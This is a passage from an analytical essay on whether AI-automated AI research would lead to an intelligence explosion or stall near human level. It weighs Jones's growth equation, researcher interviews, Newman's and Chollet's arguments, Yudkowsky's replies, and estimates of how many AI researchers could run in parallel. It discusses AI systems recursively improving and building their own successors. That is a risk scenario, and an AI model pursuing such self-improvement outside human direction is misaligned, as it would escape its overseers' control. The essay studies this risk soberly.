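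The trend also can't show what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing, but Jones's equation and the calibration give an estimate. Suppose that staff, experimental compute and training compute all stayed at today's level, with λ and β both at 1. If AI's help with research also stayed as it is now, the index would rise by about 5 points in the first year but only about 1 in the fifth. If each new point instead increased research effort by 9%, the index would rise by about 6 points in the first year and a little over 2 in the fifth. Progress would slow severely in both cases but never reach a ceiling.

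The outcome could be worse if better algorithms need ever more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an improvement helps only if there is enough compute to exploit it. In that case, if companies stopped adding compute, capabilities would reach a ceiling, however many new algorithms AI researchers discovered.

They also give a reason to doubt this extreme case. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept growing, and a company with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for algorithms of a different kind. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent. We can't predict from past data how successful such a search would be, because leading companies have not yet had to try.

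### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, while 20 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

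Diminishing returns played a smaller part in these doubts than the economic literature might suggest. Shortages of computing power came up in 11 interviews and shortages of data in 5. Field and colleagues also list disagreement about how capable a system must be before it can improve itself without human help, but their list of constraints does not include running out of easy ideas. The closest remark came from a doctoral student, who thought that language models could produce simple "low-hanging-fruit" ideas but not the kind that change a field. Fifteen researchers similarly distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

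Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out wrong. Some sceptics replied that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate.

The interviews are weak evidence about how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. They also held the interviews in August and September 2025, before most of the growth in agent use that Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

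Forecasts from the same period were cautious too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study that asked how fast effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would grow. The median expert gave a 20% chance that it would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could build every new generation by itself and still take longer each time.

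## Whether anything would place the limit near human level

Premise 5 puts the stall near the ability of expert human AI researchers. That claim needs separate support, because neither Bloom and colleagues' data nor Jones's equation gives a reason to expect a stall there in particular. Bloom and colleagues measured things like transistors, crop yields and years of life saved, and none of the constants in Jones's equation changes when an AI system catches up with the people who built it.

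Sceptics have suggested several reasons why the limit might be near human level. Each improvement might demand more ability than the last one added. Intelligence might depend on an environment and a culture that people made for themselves. Systems that learn from human work might never surpass it. Capability might also have a ceiling, even if efficiency keeps rising.

### Improvements that demand more and more ability

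Steve Newman argues in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that the effort needed for further improvements will probably rise along with AI's abilities, so the feedback loop "might converge rather than diverge". In Jones's equation, more researchers or more time can always make up for harder problems, but Newman's worry is more serious if harder problems need better researchers, not just more of them.

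Suppose a system scores 100 on some scale of research ability and finds an improvement that raises it to 103. The process continues if the next improvement requires an ability of 102, but stops if it requires 105, even if a million copies of the system work on it. This is a true ceiling, and it could occur at any level.

Progress is unlikely to stall exactly when AI systems take over the research, which happens when they are about as good at it as the human researchers. If those researchers were still finding improvements, equally able machines could find some too. For progress to stall at that point, people would have to run out of improvements just as they built machines as good at research as they were, which would be a strange coincidence unless both had the same cause.

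Most of Newman's comparisons give no reason to expect a limit near human level. Smartphone sales flattened when the market was saturated, an invasive species stops spreading when it has filled the available territory, and rockets could barely reach orbit if the Earth were moderately larger. Each of these limits has its own cause, which determines where it lies. Only one of his examples has a limit at human level. Teachers train other teachers without "a runaway spiral of educational brilliance" because human intelligence limits how well anyone can teach, but that limit comes from the teachers being human.

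Newman also predicted that progress in generative AI would flatten well short of superhuman general AI, and would resume only when developers added capabilities such as memory and iterative exploration. Developers have since worked on both, so continued progress doesn't refute his prediction.

Newman listed four signs of a takeoff, and three have at least partly appeared. AI does more than routine coding, models in some fields depend less on human data, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has dropped. The fourth is that capabilities improve quickly relative to research spending. If progress can be sustained only by exponential growth in investment, Newman counts that as evidence against a takeoff, and AI companies' spending is still growing exponentially.

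### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, offered a reason that does refer to human ability in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the same year.

Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment, other people and a culture that has accumulated knowledge for thousands of years. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known a language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Chollet thinks our environment, not our brains, now limits our intelligence. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no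 more capable than a smart person. As evidence, he says that people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve major outstanding problems or have exceptional control over their lives, as they would if brains were what mattered.

He adds that only civilisation as a whole, over a long time, can build an AI that surpasses human intelligence. Because no individual human can do this, he concludes that a superhuman AI could not design an AI smarter than itself either.

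Yudkowsky's best reply on IQ is that people differ too little to show what a very different mind could do. Nobody has had a brain 100 times larger than normal, or one that ran 10,000 times faster. Nor could a genius have inherited a complex mental ability that everyone else lacks. If such an ability depended on ten genes that each occur in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the genes much. He finds the gap between humans and chimpanzees more informative. Even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this that no human could reach the Moon.

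This shows that the range of human ability is a poor guide to what is possible, but not that another step of the same size would help as much. Chollet suggests that it might not, because smarter parts are harder to coordinate, which resembles Newman's idea of a complexity limit near human level. Yudkowsky replies that hominid brains kept growing over the last few million years, and infers that extra brain size brought increasing returns during that time. If a complexity limit began near our level, we might expect the returns to have been falling instead. But this evidence is indirect, since what helped our ancestors survive may not help with AI research.

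Chollet also argues that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. But most of those possible problems have no pattern to learn, unlike the ones we meet in practice. Yudkowsky illustrates this with coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession can learn the bias of any coin within a few hundred flips. A person can also notice when heads and tails alternate, which Laplace's rule would miss. Each of these is more general than the one before, and the theorem gives no reason to think that human intelligence is the most general possible.

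His main evidence against the argument from culture is the board game Go. People learn Go from teachers and a huge record of past games, and even the most talented person could not reinvent it alone and beat a professional. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero started without any human games and reached a far superhuman level in three days by playing against itself.

However, Go is unusually easy to learn from, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and every game has a clear winner. Chollet could say that AlphaGo Zero needed an environment to learn from, as he claims all minds do, and that this one happened to be easy to simulate. His argument is therefore weak where a machine can generate its own experience and stronger where it has to wait for the outside world. AI research falls in between, because it is mostly digital but needs computing power for experiments.

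The claim that only civilisations build AI is harder to answer. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. This suggests that groups can combine their abilities badly, but it is one game, and research is easier to divide up than a chess move. A better answer is that a company would run millions of copies of an AI researcher, which, with shared records, tools and access to everything people have published, would be more like a civilisation than an individual.

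Chollet expects civilisation to produce AI more intelligent than any single person and then to keep improving it at a roughly linear pace. Even if he is right, his argument supports slow progress past human level rather than a stall near it.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that can include the use of technology. They say that human intelligence has changed little, but what people can do with their tools has changed enormously. So if "human level" includes the tools, it rises as the tools improve.

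Chollet argues for a real ceiling in a later post, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an "optimality bound", and says that increasing it is like making a ball rounder, not making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, little is left to improve. In Thorstad's summary of Chollet's earlier work, intelligence converts experience into skill. There may well be a best possible ratio, but the comparison doesn't establish how close people are to it. A system with the same ratio as people could also become more skilled than any person if it had more experience. For example, AlphaGo Zero could play far more games in three days than anyone plays in a lifetime.

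### Learning from human work

Newman's argument about training data gives a common cause for the coincidence. Language models first learn by predicting what people have written. As they approach the level of the best experts, they run out of better examples to learn from. Newman therefore thinks human-written material is "unlikely to carry us past the level of human ability". Chan and colleagues similarly say that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman systems, and that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028.

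Even pure imitation would not hold a system at the level of one person, though. It would more likely leave the system above experts at some tasks and below them at others. A model can learn from the work of specialists in every field, so it may know more than any of them, but it may fall short of them where their skills were never written down. Newman quotes a journalist and an AI researcher who often found that an expert had a solid answer to a question but had not bothered to record it.

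A developer also doesn't have to train a model to imitate people. The original AlphaGo learned from human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero played better without using any, and its design was much simpler. Chan and colleagues report that recent progress in mathematics and coding depends on a similar approach, reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. A proof or program that passes the check earns the reward even if no person could have written it, so human ability doesn't set a maximum.

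Newman partly accepts this. After the AI researcher Jeremy Howard pointed out that developers were already training models on other models' output, Newman added that developers might be able to use extra computation to improve a model's output and then train the next model on it. He saw no guarantee that this would start a self-reinforcing cycle. The process could fail if extra computation stopped producing better answers, but that would not necessarily happen at human level.

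The limit from human data is therefore a serious obstacle mainly where a human expert's opinion is the only available test of an answer.

### Games, mathematics and code

Chess and Go are good tests of premise 5 because returns to computation diminish in both. According to the survey that Thorstad cites, exponential growth in computing power raised programs' ratings only linearly. The programs still passed the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo Zero far exceeded the best human Go players in 2017.

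To see why human level made no difference, suppose that each tenfold increase in computation adds 200 rating points. A program equal to the world champion then needs 100 times as much computation to become a ten-to-one favourite, which takes 400 points. It would have needed the same hundredfold increase to rise from a ten-to-one outsider to the champion's level. The 200-point figure is invented, but if every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, a given rise in rating requires the same multiple of computation below the champion's level as above it.

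We can't tell from the games whether AI could make such steps by itself, because people supplied the bigger computers. The games are evidence against a limit at human level but not against premise 3. They are also narrow, and an AI researcher has to do much more than win a game with fixed rules.

AI systems now do parts of that wider job well. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks that took seconds in 2023. In one case, AI systems working on their own found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. In some situations, they also predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Cunningham and colleagues note that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

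On the other hand, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks, drawn from the company's own research, that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Checks can also miss much of what matters. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Whitfill and others, which found that many AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests were not good enough for the software projects to accept.

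AI systems have gone well past experts at some tasks while remaining behind at others, and the differences seem to depend partly on how easily a computer can check the results. This doesn't look like a barrier at human level, which we would expect to make systems reach expert performance at one task after another and then stay there.

### Tasks with slow or unclear feedback

How far these successes carry over depends on how many other tasks allow similar training. In AI research, agents can change a program, run it and see whether it got faster. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. Someone who decides which research programme to fund may wait years for a result, and even then may not know whether the decision was good.

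Slow feedback explains why AI might not pull ahead of human experts quickly, but not why it would stop at their level, because experts also have to wait for a medical trial to end. Unclear feedback is a bigger problem. If no measurement distinguishes good judgement from bad, developers may have little to train on except human opinions, and the limit from human data applies again.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. In their account, self-improvement needs only the narrow kind. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate while broad capabilities slowed or even reached a ceiling, if each gain in efficiency added less to them than the last.

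The superelasticity measures this fading effect. It is the percentage change in how strongly capability responds to efficiency when efficiency rises by 1%. For broad capabilities to accelerate, the strength of the feedback loops plus the superelasticity must be more than 1.

For example, suppose that the loops have a combined strength of 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3. With each doubling of efficiency:

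- efficiency grows about 15% faster than before
- the benefit to broad capability from the next doubling is about 19% smaller
- broad capability grows about 7% more slowly.

If the first doubling makes the system 10% more capable on some scale, the second adds about 8% and the third about 6%. Even after infinitely many doublings, the system would be only 66% more capable than at the start. If these diminishing benefits began around the time AI took over the research, capability would level off not far above human level while efficiency continued to accelerate.

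This is the most convincing way for premise 5 to be true, because it requires no strange coincidence. Current methods might be good enough to surpass people at improving algorithms but lack the data to surpass them at much else. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the evidence suggests a superelasticity near zero, meaning capability has kept responding to efficiency about as strongly as before. Their evidence comes largely from tests that someone can score, so it is weaker for tasks with unclear feedback, where this response is most likely to fade.

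They also say that skill at easily checked tasks may eventually carry over to tasks that are harder to check. If it doesn't, AI would still continue to improve at mathematics, programming and algorithm design while remaining at or below human level in other work, so it would not stall near human level in everything. And if AI research depends on judgement that no one can train AI systems to have, they might never fully take over the research, and people would still be directing it when progress slowed.

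### How much better software could get

Another approach is to estimate how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025) did this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, as part of a model of how large a software explosion could become. They asked various people how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large those gains might be, then had others review the results.

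Part of the estimate covers specific improvements, which are easier to judge. The rest is a factor of 3 to 30 for all other possible improvements. The authors added this factor after a reviewer pointed out that further fundamental advances were possible, because leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. In a discussion of the post, one of its authors called this factor "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the whole estimate should have a much wider range.

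The range of 3 to 30 alone makes a tenfold difference, which is 15 months of progress at a steady doubling time of 4.5 months. The range is also a collection of guesses, and people who have thought about ways to beat the brain may be unusually optimistic. We therefore can't use the estimate to say how far above human level the limit lies.

The claim that the limit is at least as high as the brain's efficiency is easier to defend, because the brain shows that this efficiency is physically possible, whether or not current methods can match it. The limit would equal the brain's efficiency only if evolution had found the best possible design. Even then, a company could build a system with more computing power than a brain, or run the same design faster.

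Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, designs better chips and helps build more of them. Each will eventually level off, but better chips could continue to raise capabilities after software has stopped improving. Forethought also warns that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits, so a stall near human level is still possible even though those limits don't require one.

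### What "twice as intelligent" would mean

It is hard to say how far above human level a system is without a scale of intelligence. Thorstad notes that the best computer chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years. Thorstad finds this implausible and asks anyone who makes such claims to explain what kind of intelligence could have grown that much and why more of it would make a machine proportionally better at designing AI.

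Being more intelligent is not the same as being better at designing AI. Chalmers argues that small differences in ability can matter greatly, since Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design other machines at all.

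Efficiency gains don't clearly lead to equal gains in ability. Even if a company uses them to train a better model rather than to run more copies, the improvement may be small by some measures. Thorstad points out that in the usual scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used in training. If that power were 0.05, for example, a thousandfold increase in computation would reduce the error by only 29%. But we can't infer from this how much more useful the model would be, because a modest drop in error could still be the difference between a model that can't write a working program and one that can.

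Thorstad's objection is a good argument against predictions that AI will become a thousand times as intelligent as a person. It applies equally to predictions of a stall "near" human level, because they also need a scale to measure the distance. A system that makes half as many mistakes as the best expert might seem only slightly better on a test, but it could complete much longer projects without help.

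One practical way to compare an AI system with humans is to ask how many expert researchers it would take to match its work. This avoids having to define intelligence, but it doesn't work for every problem. If thousands of good chess players together can't beat Kasparov, no number of them is equivalent to him. Similarly, a more able system might solve research problems that no number of ordinary experts could, and a stall at human level would rule out that kind of advantage.

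### What a stall at human level would leave in place

A stall in ability would not limit how many AI researchers a developer could run. By Chan and colleagues' token calculation, a single developer could run about 20 million. Even their lowest estimate, 2 million, is hundreds of times the research staff of a leading company.

Newman reached a similar figure by another route in the GPT-4 era, using what he called "very handwavy numbers":

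1. ChatGPT had about 100 million users, and he assumed that each used it for a minute a day.
2. He supposed that a company would give AI research twice as much computing power as ChatGPT used. This would be enough for 200 million minutes a day, or about 140,000 AI researchers working around the clock.
3. Working without breaks gives each of them about four times a person's yearly hours, for a total of about 560,000 full-time researchers.
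4. He expected them to be more productive per hour because they would be more focused and communicate faster, and rounded the total to about a million.

Newman guessed that about 10,000 people would contribute to the first human-level system, so the workforce would grow about a hundredfold. Like Chan and colleagues' estimate, his depends on how much computation an expert-level system needs. Newman expected the first such system to need much more than ChatGPT, but he assumed that the company would have enough extra computing power to make up for the difference. If the company didn't, the workforce would be smaller at first.

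The number would probably rise after that, even if AI systems became no more capable. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's computing power kept pace and the developer used the same share to run AI researchers, 20 million would become 66 million after one year and about 720 million after three. More efficient software would raise the number further. Chan and colleagues caution that experiments, supply chains and regulation could prevent even superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technological progress, and the same obstacles would slow a human-level workforce of any size.
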